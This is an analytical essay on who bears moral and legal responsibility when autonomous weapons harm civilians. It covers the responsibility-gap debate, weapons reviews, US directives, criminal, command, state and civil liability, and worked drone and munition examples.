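When a car or a gun does harm, people usually hold its operator responsible. If it did not behave according to its specification, they may blame the manufacturer instead, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes. Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn fit neither pattern. His argument has three steps:

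1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour.
2. The manufacturers and operators of learning machines cannot predict their behaviour, even in principle.
3. So the manufacturers and operators are not responsible for what those machines do.

Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines or accept a responsibility gap, meaning that for some of a machine's acts, no person can fairly be held responsible. He considered the first option unrealistic.

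The word "predict" has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means forecasting each act, the second premise is true of many machines, but the first is false. A company that knowingly sells weak tyres is responsible for the crashes they cause, although it cannot forecast which tyre will burst. If "predict" means knowing the kinds of failure and roughly how common they are, the first premise is plausible, but the second is false of many autonomous systems. Even the radar that learned to ignore a jammer had a weakness its designer could have found by analysing the design. So the argument works only when nobody could have foreseen even the kind of behaviour that occurred.

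The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's claim as a matter of degree: the less people can control a complex technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. This version is easier to accept, but designers still bear a good deal of responsibility because they choose a machine's sensors, limits and fallbacks.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. He argued as follows:

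1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
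5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first step by saying that we owe it to our enemies to have someone accept responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. He allows that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to a weapon that makes such deaths normal.

However, Sparrow does not think unpredictability alone creates the responsibility gap. If a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people cannot always predict it, he says, using it is like firing long-range artillery. The officer who gives the order accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and remains responsible if they do. The gap appears only when a machine acts on something like its own reasons, and he thought the weapons of 2007 did not yet do this. A designer therefore cannot use his argument as an excuse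 when a drone picks its route at random or sometimes mistakes a tractor for a tank.

His remark about disclosure offers more of an excuse, but it goes too far. Suppose a drone's brakes fail on one landing in 100, and the designer could fix them in an afternoon but only warns the buyer. A buyer who uses the drone anyway shares the responsibility, but the warning does not excuse the designer for leaving the fault in place.

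### Four conditions for blame

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022) list four conditions that, on the classic view, a person must meet before others can fairly praise or blame them for an effect. The table applies these conditions to the designer of a drone that attacks a tractor because its software mistook it for a tank.

| Condition | What it requires | The designer and the tractor |
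|---|---|---|
| Intention | The person meant to bring about the effect | Not met |
| Causation | The person's decision or action led to the effect | Met, since there would have been no attack without the drone |
| Understanding of consequences | The person understood the effects and their moral importance | Not met for this attack, but met for attacks of this kind if the designer knew that the software confuses tractors with tanks |
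| Choice | The person could have done something else | Usually met |

Taddeo and Blanchard think unpredictability causes problems for the first three. They set the fourth aside because it raises the question of free will, which does not depend on AI.

Their point about causation is that someone can mean to cause one thing without meaning to cause what results from it. This is true, but it concerns intention. A causal chain still connects the designer to the tractor, although investigators may find it hard to trace.

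The condition of intention clearly fails, but people often blame others for harm they did not intend, as when a driver hits a cyclist while texting. Taddeo and Blanchard accept that such negligence covers ordinary failures, which people could and should have prevented. They argue that some behaviour of autonomous weapons is different, because it follows correctly from the way the system adapts to its surroundings and nobody could have anticipated it. The dispute therefore depends mostly on the third condition, and on whether understanding a kind of consequence is enough.

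### The argument from foreseeable kinds

The case for holding designers responsible does not require them to have foreseen the particular attack:

1. The designer foresees a kind of failure, such as attacks on tractors.
2. The designer chooses to build or release the system anyway.
3. The designer can change how often the failure happens or how much harm it does.
4. People are responsible for risks to others that they foresee, choose to impose and could reduce.
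5. So the designer is responsible for releasing the system with that risk, although nobody foresaw the particular attack.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) support the fourth step in their reply to Sparrow. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but understand too little to be blamed themselves. Simpson and Müller answer that a militia leader who arms children and sends them to fight is undoubtedly responsible. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone.

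They accept that a gap can exist elsewhere, for example when young children commit a terrible crime that their parents could not reasonably have foreseen. But those parents did not give their children a weapon and a task, whereas the people who field an autonomous weapon do both.

A designer can also be responsible for some deaths without anyone knowing which ones. Suppose a drone attacks tractors on 20 of every 10,000 sightings. Requiring it to take a second look from another angle would prevent 15 of those attacks, but would delay each attack on a real tank by four seconds. If the designer leaves out the second look and a farmer dies, there is a 75% chance that it would have saved him, and nobody may ever find out whether it would have. The designer still has to justify allowing those 15 attacks in order to strike tanks four seconds sooner.

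### What developers say they do

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), an early interview study, reports interviews with six people at five companies in Finland about how they dealt with ethical questions in AI. The companies worked in general software, healthcare, industrial processes, consulting and vehicles. All six worried that their systems might behave unpredictably, and the researchers concluded that developers regard some unpredictability as inevitable with machine learning.

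They had prepared for it in different ways. The healthcare developer had removed functions and narrowed the use of machine learning, and said the team could so far explain all the system's faulty results. The consultant used the system only in confined spaces. The vehicle company had backup systems. Others chose more representative training data, traced errors to their causes or ran pilots before a full release. Some had planned little beyond being willing to react and apologise.

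These developers took the first and third steps of the argument, since they expected a kind of failure and acted to make it rarer or less harmful. But they also felt that, once they had taken precautions, the main responsibility lay with the user. Vakkuri and colleagues noticed that this fits badly with their finding that developers thought users lacked the technical knowledge to benefit from details of how a system works. If users cannot understand a risk, they are poorly placed to take responsibility for it.

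The study shows that some developers reason this way, but not how many do. The researchers interviewed only six people and acknowledge that so few cannot represent an industry. They also warn that developers in other countries may think differently. None of the companies was described as a weapons maker, and the interviews took place years before today's AI agents existed.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests how a military user might understand the risk well enough to accept it. She proposes that commands work with a system during development, exercises and simulations, and then set out in a written directive what it may do. Simulations would be slowed down for fast systems, so that people could examine each decision, and sped up for slow ones, such as an underwater drone on a long voyage. She presents this as a method to develop further. A commander could still misjudge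 a situation that no simulation included.

### Where the argument fails

The first step does not hold if nobody could have foreseen the failure. Devitt says that people can be excused from moral responsibility for outcomes they could not have foreseen. But merely not having thought of a failure is a weaker excuse. The designers of the F-22s that failed at the international date line, for example, could have thought to test what happened there.

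Whether a failure was foreseeable also depends on how broadly we describe it. Designers can always foresee that something will go wrong and can never foresee exactly when and where, so neither can be the standard. A reasonable test is whether designers could have used the description to decide what to examine or change. "It may attack farm vehicles" passes this test. "It may behave strangely" is too vague to suggest a particular fix, although it is a reason to limit the warhead and range.

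Designers can limit the harm a system does even when nobody can guess what will cause it to fail. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a machine's hardware and software restrict what it can do, however unpredictable it is. So a designer who gives a drone a far larger warhead than its task requires is partly responsible for the size of the explosion, even if nobody could have foreseen why the drone attacked.

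Hidden misuse weakens the second step. Suppose a company sells an armed patrol drone for use in empty desert, and the buyer secretly uses it in a town. The company chose to release the drone but did not choose this risk. Simpson and Müller similarly hold a driver responsible if he takes a 7-ton truck over a bridge with a posted limit of 5 tons and the bridge collapses. The company loses this excuse once it learns of the misuse. If it then sends a software update that improves the drone's performance in towns, it is choosing to help the buyer misuse it.

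The second step can also fail for a designer who was overruled. Suppose an engineer asks for the second look, her manager refuses because of the four seconds, and the company releases the drone. Her objection shifts most of the responsibility to the manager and proves that the manager knew about the problem. She remains responsible for what she could still do, such as refusing to sign a false safety report. It is harder to say how much she has to risk beyond that, because an engineer who resigns may lose her income without changing the drone.

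The third step fails for someone who cannot reduce the risk. A firm that supplies a general-purpose camera, for example, may not know that its customer is building a weapon.

### To blame, answerable or owing repair

Even where the argument succeeds, the designer may not deserve blame. Doctors foresee that a few patients will react badly to a vaccine, and they choose to give it anyway. They have to be able to defend that choice, and they usually can.

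Simpson and Müller explain the difference with a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that a system ought to have given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. A bridge might have to last 100 years, carry vehicles of up to 5 tons and survive an earthquake of magnitude 5. If it collapses in conditions it should have survived, the engineer, the inspector or a user is responsible. If it collapses after rain expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

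They add the example of a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. Only data from many patients, not one patient's hallucinations, can show whether the drug meets this standard. If it does, the company is not to blame for selling it, but it is still responsible for the harm to a patient who hallucinates and may owe that patient compensation.

A designer can therefore be responsible in several ways after a drone kills a farmer. She is to blame if she did something wrong, such as leaving out a cheap safeguard. She is answerable if others are entitled to know what she decided and why, even if she did nothing wrong. She or her employer may also be obliged to make amends, which can mean paying the family and correcting the software. Non-determinism can affect whether she is to blame, because it affects what she could foresee, but it has much less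 effect on whether she owes an explanation or amends.

Non-determinism can make it harder to give a good explanation of a system's decisions. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises four kinds of responsibility gap identified by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain a decision, no explanation to the public from its institutions, or nobody with enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent the harm. A designer can do something about each of the last three. For example, the recorded seeds and sensor data that let investigators replay a flight can also help them explain an attack.

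*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap cannot be closed "fatalists", and those who think existing institutions can cope with it "deflationists". The deflationists have a good case on repair, since a government can compensate a family without finding anyone guilty. Their case is weaker on blame, because some families want to know who did wrong and will not accept money instead.

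Simpson and Müller require that autonomous weapons put civilians at less risk than if only humans fought, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. Suppose a human force would unjustly kill 40 civilians in a campaign, a force with autonomous weapons would kill 30, and one with the best available software would kill 20. The force that kills 30 meets the first condition but not the second. If the force uses the best software and 20 civilians die, Simpson and Müller would say that nobody is to blame for those deaths, although each is a tragedy and infringes a person's rights.

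They leave open whether autonomous weapons will reduce the risk. Their comparison also assumes that the same war would take place either way. One of the main arguments against autonomous weapons listed in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is that they make wars or killings more likely. If these weapons halved the risk to civilians in each operation but led a government to launch three times as many operations, the total risk would rise by half.

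### Luck

Suppose two designers release identical munitions with the same known risk and safeguards. One designer's munition strays into an empty field, and the other's hits a school. Many people would blame the second designer more, although both made the same choice, a phenomenon philosophers call moral luck.

The argument from foreseeable kinds implies that the two designers are equally to blame or equally blameless, because they are responsible for the choice to release. A force should therefore investigate a munition that lands in an empty field as seriously as one that hits a school, since it may reveal the same bad decision. The deaths at the school do, however, create a duty of repair that the landing in the field does not.

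A civilian death can still be evidence that a design team was careless. Suppose 10% of design teams are careless, and their products have a 10% chance of killing a civilian, compared with 1% for careful teams' products. If a product kills a civilian, the chance that its team was careless rises from 10% to about 53%. That is a good reason to investigate the team, but almost half of the teams investigated for this reason would have been careful.

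### Is the machine more like a soldier or a shell?

A commander who sends a well-trained soldier on patrol is usually not to blame if the soldier, without warning and against orders, murders a prisoner. Designers and commanders may seem to deserve the same excuse when a machine does something they neither ordered nor expected.

The comparison with a soldier fails because the soldier can be blamed. He understood the order, knew that murder was wrong and can be punished. When a machine attacks a prisoner, there is no such soldier to blame. Sparrow concludes that perhaps nobody is responsible. Simpson and Müller would instead consider the people who gave the machine its task.

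Designers also have more power over a machine than officers have over a soldier. They can run it through the same situation 10,000 times, change its software and have its firing circuit disconnect when it leaves a permitted area. But an officer can ask a soldier what he would do in an unfamiliar situation and draw on a lifetime's experience of other people. A drone that behaves well in all those tests may still fail in a way that no sane person would.

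An ordinary shell with a known dud rate (the proportion that fail to explode) is a better comparison for a merely non-deterministic machine. Everyone involved knows that some shells will fail, though not which ones, as with the munition that strays once in 1,000 releases. An army that fires such shells cannot call the injuries from duds unforeseeable, and it has good reason to clear the ground afterwards.

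This comparison has limits too. A shell's dud rate depends mostly on its manufacture, storage and the ground it hits, while an enemy can raise an autonomous weapon's error rate with decoys. A dud also stays roughly where it fell, but an autonomous munition that makes a mistake may fly on and choose a different target. The designer of an autonomous weapon therefore has to consider more kinds of failure, but also has more ways to prevent them.

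Sparrow also objects that treating autonomous weapons like artillery implies that people can have less confidence in a weapon as it becomes more autonomous, although buyers expect "smart" weapons to be more reliable. But a weapon can hit the right target more often than artillery and still make rare, unexpected mistakes. Its users can be responsible for those mistakes, as gunners are for stray shells.

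### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard call responsibility meaningful when it is justified and fair and the person accepts it as a judgement on their own character. They think it would be unfair to impose such responsibility on people for behaviour that nobody could foresee. But people can take it on willingly, through what Taddeo and Blanchard call a moral gambit. Someone who designs, develops or deploys an autonomous weapon can accept in advance that they will be to blame for whatever it does, while hoping that nothing goes wrong.

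In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens had earlier proposed a similar idea, "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing would accept along with their office. Taddeo and Blanchard object that responsibility attached to a job can be purely nominal and can make the holder a scapegoat. In their version, people take the gambit voluntarily and must understand the technology and the place where the weapon will operate. They also want armed forces to buy interpretable systems, keep records of development, audit the results and have a process for redress.

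Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, meaning weapons intended to disable people without killing or permanently injuring them, or to damage equipment. With a lethal weapon, they say, the person would be gambling with other people's lives. A weapon that may pick the wrong human target does not respect civilians' immunity from attack. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that even if soldiers give up their right not to be killed, they do so on the understanding that the enemy will kill them deliberately and under shared rules, not because a machine did something unintended.

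Accepting blame in advance probably cannot make a person blameworthy. Someone who agrees to take the blame for tomorrow's weather has done nothing wrong if it rains. However, a promise can create an obligation, as when someone guarantees a friend's loan and has to pay if the friend defaults. Accepting blame in advance therefore does more to establish who must explain and repair the harm than who is guilty.

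Making the gambit voluntary also creates a problem, because a designer could release a drone without accepting responsibility for its unpredictable behaviour. Taddeo and Blanchard would say that the designer should not have released it. But it would be strange if this designer were less responsible than a colleague who had accepted responsibility. The argument from foreseeable kinds avoids this result, because it makes both of them responsible for the risks they knew about.

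A more serious difficulty is that the line between lethal and non-lethal weapons depends on a weapon's purpose, but the reason for drawing it is the danger to other people's lives. A drone built to destroy parked radar trucks is non-lethal on this definition, even if it operates in a crowded town. A drone built to kill the crew of a warship far out at sea is lethal, although it may put fewer civilians at risk. Taddeo and Blanchard recognise that a non-lethal weapon can kill by accident, and they require strong assurance that the risk is as low as possible. They leave the acceptable level of risk to further work. Once that level is set, it is unclear why it should not also apply to lethal weapons, at least for the danger to civilians.

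Armies also risk lives unpredictably when they fire artillery. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later argument by Sparrow, argues that armies show enemy soldiers the same respect whether they use autonomous weapons or accepted ones. Taddeo and Blanchard could answer that gunners know how widely their shells scatter, whereas nobody knows the full range of mistakes an adaptive weapon could make. That is a good reason to forbid lethal weapons whose errors nobody has been able to bound, but a weaker reason to forbid those whose errors are well understood.

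In later work, Blanchard and colleagues, including Novelli and Floridi, describe unpredictability as a spectrum and say that regulators should consider it together with other risks. A very unpredictable system might be acceptable in some conditions if it could do only negligible harm. This makes a rule based on purpose alone harder to defend, though it does not commit them to allowing lethal weapons.

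### When many people contribute

The discussion so far has mostly treated "the designer" as one person, but an autonomous weapon has hundreds of contributors. Suppose a supplier states that its camera works poorly in fog. The team that builds the drone assumes clear weather, and a manager who has not read the camera's specification approves flights all year round. A drone then attacks a bus in fog. Each decision could be harmless without the others, and nobody intended or expected the result.

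If people are responsible only for outcomes they could have prevented, some group decisions leave nobody responsible. According to *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a way of making decisions has a responsibility gap when no member is counterfactually responsible. Suppose three officials vote unanimously to release a faulty drone, and two votes are enough. None of them could have stopped the release by voting differently, so all three would be excused under this test.

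Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe a measure that avoids this result. It gives each person a causal responsibility of

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would have made this person's action decisive. In the unanimous vote of three, one other official would have had to change sides, so N is 1 and each official scores ½. In a vote of two to one, N is 0 for both members of the majority, and each scores 1. In a unanimous vote of five, each scores ⅓. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so adding more people to a committee does not divide a fixed amount of responsibility into smaller shares. They measure each person's causal role, and someone with a high score may still have had a good excuse.

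Douer and Meyer consider this measure unsuitable for design because it is based on known past actions. Their own model estimates a human's average contribution to future outcomes. They found that this contribution is often low even when the person has major functions. The model assumes that conditions do not change and that the human's and the machine's characteristics are fully known. They warn that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame when a system fails although they had little control over it. The Patriot operator who approved the machine's mistaken identification of a British aircraft was at risk of this. A designer who adds an approval button mainly so that there is someone to blame distributes responsibility less fairly.

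Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility. Developers would be responsible for what their design caused, and officers for what their orders allowed. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that information tends to lose detail as it passes up the chain, so a general may be formally responsible for a risk that only a technician understood. They admit that this is a practical problem that better reporting could solve.

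Floridi has proposed holding everyone in the network responsible for a bad outcome, regardless of fault, so that they all have a reason to be careful. This could help in the bus case, because the supplier, the builders and the manager would each have a reason to ask what the others had assumed. But as Taddeo and Blanchard point out, the proposal does not identify anyone who deserves blame. Individuals may also feel that little depends on them if everyone is responsible for everything.

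Another remedy is to have one person make the final decision. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem about certain group decisions, such as those in which members rank candidates on several criteria. If such a procedure has neither a responsibility gap nor "fragmentation" of responsibility, one member must determine the result alone. The theorem does not cover every way of building a weapon, but it suggests that a single clear answer to who decided requires giving up shared control of the decision. The manager who approved the flights in fog already had the final say, but she did not know a fact that the camera's supplier had written down.

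## What does the law require of designers, states and commanders?

A manager who approves flights in fog may deserve moral blame, but a court can convict her only if a law forbade what she did and a prosecutor proves she had the state of mind that law requires. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general rules of international humanitarian law, which governs how people fight wars, still apply to them. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) note that states have agreed on this at the United Nations, and also that people must keep responsibility because nobody can hold a machine accountable. It is much less clear how a court would apply these principles to a weapon whose makers expected it to make some mistakes.

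### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Many of the rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts some of its rules as customary law.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. The protocol also forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, but it sets no maximum error rate. Gunners do not break the rule every time a shell misses, and a drone is not unlawful just because it occasionally mistakes a tractor for a tank. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. A soldier can notice that he is unsure, but the designer of an autonomous weapon has to decide in advance which classifier scores count as doubt. The score can be high even when the classifier is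 wrong, as when it labels a cow a tank with 99.8% confidence.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty does not say whether "expected" means a statistical average. Suppose two weapons each kill one civilian per attack on average. The first kills one civilian every time, while the second kills nobody in 99 attacks out of 100 and 100 people in the remaining one. A lawyer who uses the average will treat the weapons alike, but a lawyer who asks what will probably happen in the next attack will count one death for the first and none for the second. Neither method is adequate alone, because the average does not show that a single attack could kill 100 people and the most likely outcome excludes that possibility.

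The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A pilot can do this until the moment of release, but nobody can do it for a loitering munition that has been out of radio contact for an hour, unless the munition itself can recognise the problem. The limits on area and time that designers build in therefore matter legally as well as technically, because they restrict how out of date a commander's information can be when the weapon acts on it.

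### What a weapons review has to ask

Article 36 of the protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If a weapon's effects vary, its use may be lawful in some circumstances and prohibited in others.

Suppose a munition attacks 95% of the military trucks it meets and, by mistake, 1% of the civilian trucks. On a road near the front where half the trucks are military, it will attack 95 military trucks and one civilian truck for every 200 it meets, so about 1% of its attacks are on civilian trucks. On a busy road where only one truck in 100 is military, it will attack 95 military trucks and 99 civilian trucks for every 10,000 it meets, so about 51% of its attacks are on civilian trucks. The munition's error rates are the same on both roads, but a reviewer could reasonably approve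 it for the first and should forbid it on the second.

A reviewer who receives a single error rate should therefore ask how it was measured and how it changes with location, weather and the enemy's countermeasures. The reviewer also needs to know what the weapon tends to mistake for a target, how much harm one mistake could do, and which software changes will require another review. The approval should state the conditions it covers in words an officer can apply in the field, not just that the weapon is "lawful if used properly".

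Pressure for speed can make such a review difficult. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up the fielding of weapons against drones. Under the order, lawyers should finish their reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials should reuse approvals and test results from other parts of the government for commanders who face the same threat. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

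Ten days may be enough for a gun that a crew aims at a single drone, and delay can also lead to deaths. But commanders can face the same enemy drone in very different places, and a test in an empty desert is little help in predicting where debris will land in a port. The order partly allows for this, since approvals cover particular uses and a service may repeat a safety review if a material change creates new risk.

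### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer who chooses the area, the time and the type of target may be exercising enough judgement, depending on the weapon and its use.

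Testers must show that the weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Engineers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. An unmanned semi-autonomous weapon that loses its radio link must not pick new targets for itself. Changes to a system after its operational tests require further testing.

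Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The Deputy Secretary may waive the review for urgent military need. The directive is internal policy, so a civilian injured by a weapon cannot sue on the ground that an official ignored the directive.

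In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays The Washington Post. The 2023 version is therefore the latest public one. The Pentagon did change its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV, the doctrine now envisages systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" without supplying them.

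### Four kinds of liability

When a weapon kills a civilian, several kinds of legal responsibility may follow, each with its own test.

| Liability | Who answers | What the accuser has to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | An individual | A forbidden act, a causal link to any required harm, and a guilty state of mind | Punishment |
| Command | A superior | A subordinate's crime that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Punishment |
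| State | A government | A breach of international law by someone whose acts count as the state's | A duty to stop and to make reparation |
| Civil | Usually a company or a government | Harm, and a ground in national law such as a defective design | Compensation |

Command responsibility is of limited use here because it depends on a subordinate's crime, and a machine cannot commit one. If a drone misidentifies a truck and no person has committed a crime, the doctrine does not apply to the commander. It would apply if a captain did nothing despite knowing that a lieutenant was deliberately using drones to attack civilians.

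### How a programmer could be guilty

In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found failings by both the company and the safety driver, who was allegedly streaming television at the time. Prosecutors charged the driver, but the criminal investigation of Uber ended without charges. Bo uses the case in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* to show how attention tends to focus on the user of an autonomous machine rather than its programmers. She examines when programmers could themselves be guilty of committing crimes with a machine.

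The first difficulty is causation. A programmer may finish her code two years before an attack and thousands of kilometres away. In the meantime, the buyer may retrain the software, a commander may choose a crowded area, and an enemy may hide behind civilian vehicles. A defence lawyer can argue that any of these events broke the causal link between the code and a death. Bo's test is whether the programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and whether preventing it was part of her job. By this test, an engineer who trained a munition to recognise trucks could be causally responsible when it attacks a milk lorry it should have recognised. She would have a much better defence if the buyer had secretly retrained it. The engineer who wrote the munition's battery software would not be responsible.

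So the passage of time alone does not excuse a programmer. An enemy's use of decoys does not necessarily excuse her either, because weapons designers know that enemies use deception.

Bo is more lenient about errors in training data. Writing about self-driving cars, she says the programmer arguably could not foresee the risk created by wrongly labelled training images. This seems too generous as a general rule, because a programmer who doesn't know which labels are wrong can still check a sample. If 1% of the labels are wrong, carefully checking 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). A programmer who finds errors this way can foresee the risk, and it may be negligent not to check at all.

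### Intent, recklessness and negligence

The crime requires a state of mind as well as causation. A programmer who trains a munition to attack ambulances intends the result. If she wants only to destroy the army trucks beside them, but knows the munition will almost certainly attack the ambulances too, she acts with knowledge. If she knows there is a serious and unjustified risk that it will attack ambulances and releases it anyway, she is reckless. If she never considered ambulances, although a competent programmer would have, she is negligent.

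The statute of the International Criminal Court requires intent and knowledge unless a rule provides otherwise. For a consequence, this means the person meant to cause it or knew it would occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted the second option as requiring virtual certainty, so recklessness is not enough. Additional Protocol I instead uses the word "wilfully" for attacks on civilians. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that this word includes recklessness but not negligence, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo.

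The two approaches lead to different results for a designer who knew of a serious risk, and Bo and colleagues say that autonomous weapons reopen this old dispute. Neither approach allows a merely negligent designer to be convicted, because war crimes are among the gravest offences in law and people in war often have to act quickly on bad information. But this rule doesn't cover failing to check something, which may be the most common way that people in a design office harm civilians. Bo and colleagues also point out that international law has no agreed definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack and does not make it a crime to neglect precautions. National law can fill part of the gap, since many countries punish people who cause death by gross negligence.

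A court is unlikely to treat a small risk of error as knowledge just because a weapon is used many times. The designer of the munition that strays once in 1,000 releases can be almost certain of at least one stray in a campaign of 5,000, and a prosecutor might argue that she was therefore aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. However, a charge normally concerns a particular attack, and the chance of error in that attack was only 1 in 1,000. The makers of ordinary shells also know that some will land among civilians, so if this knowledge were enough, almost every arms maker would be guilty. The argument has more force against a commander who sends many unreliable weapons into one crowded place.

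### Suing the manufacturer

Victims might expect a civil claim to be easier, because they do not have to prove a guilty mind. In the United States, a company that builds a weapon for the government has a strong defence. The Supreme Court set it out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned. His father claimed that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if it meets these conditions:

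1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The first condition is harder to meet with a learned classifier. Officials may have specified that a munition must recognise trucks, while the company chose the training images and the network. The company then made the design decisions that caused the mistake, and it is harder to argue that the government approved them. The second condition can favour the company, because a munition that misidentifies 1% of civilian trucks conforms to its specification if the contract allows that error rate.

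American law also excludes claims against the government that arise from combat in wartime, and courts have extended this protection to contractors. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build the system, but a federal appeals court rejected their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Four years later, in a settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

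### One farmer's truck

The munition in the two-roads example can show how these rules work together. Its American manufacturer knows from tests that it attacks 1% of civilian trucks by mistake. A US commander launches one, and it destroys a farmer's truck and kills the driver.

Suppose first that the commander knew the rate. If he used the munition on the road near the front, only about one attack in 100 would be wrong, and he had probably taken a risk that the law allows, provided that he had also checked for civilians. If he used it on the busy road, he knew that the next attack was about as likely to hit a civilian truck as a military one. Under the reasoning in Galić's case, a court could convict him of a reckless attack on civilians. The International Criminal Court's stricter test would be harder to meet, since 51% is far from virtual certainty. If he had launched ten munitions that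 each made one attack, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one attack on a civilian truck would be about 99.9% (1 − 0.49^10). The prosecutor's case on knowledge would then be much stronger. (An American commander could come before that court only in some circumstances, because the United States is not a member.)

If nobody had told the commander about the rate, he would lack the knowledge that either test requires. He might still have been negligent, since an officer who launches a new weapon ought to ask what errors it makes, but negligence is seldom a war crime. The person who withheld the figure would not automatically be guilty in his place, because helping with a war crime generally requires someone to have committed one, and the commander did not. A prosecutor would probably have to rely on national offences such as homicide by gross negligence, or fraud if the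 company had lied to its customer.

The liability of the commander's superior depends on what the superior knew about the commander. If a general learns that the commander keeps using the munition on busy roads despite knowing the odds, and does nothing, the general could be guilty through command responsibility. If the commander never knew the odds and committed no crime, the general cannot be guilty in this way.

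The state's position changes less. A government acts through all its officials, so it cannot escape responsibility by saying that the commander did not know a figure its own procurement office had. Its failure to pass on the figure may itself show that it did not take feasible precautions. A government that the company deceived has a better defence, because a private company's acts do not usually count as the state's, although the farmer's family could still ask why the weapons review missed the problem. In either case, a lawyer would have to show that the strike broke a rule, which Bo and colleagues say is difficult when nobody intended the harm.

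In a civil claim, whether the company told the government matters more than whether anyone told the commander. If the company reported the rate and an official forgot to put it in the manual, the company has met its duty to warn, even though the commander never heard of it. If the company hid the rate, it loses the contractor defence but may still be immune because the strike took place in combat. The farmer's family could therefore find that the commander knew too little to be guilty, the official was only negligent, and the company was immune, which would leave a payment from the government as their best hope.

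### Responsibilities along the chain

One way to prevent this outcome is to give each person in the chain a specific duty in advance. In the case of the farmer's truck, the tester would record the error rate for each type of road, the programme manager would put it in the manual, and the reviewing lawyer would use it to set a limit on use. The trainer would make sure officers understood the limit, and the commander would obey it. Each would sign for their step, so that investigators could see who had not passed on the warning or acted on it.

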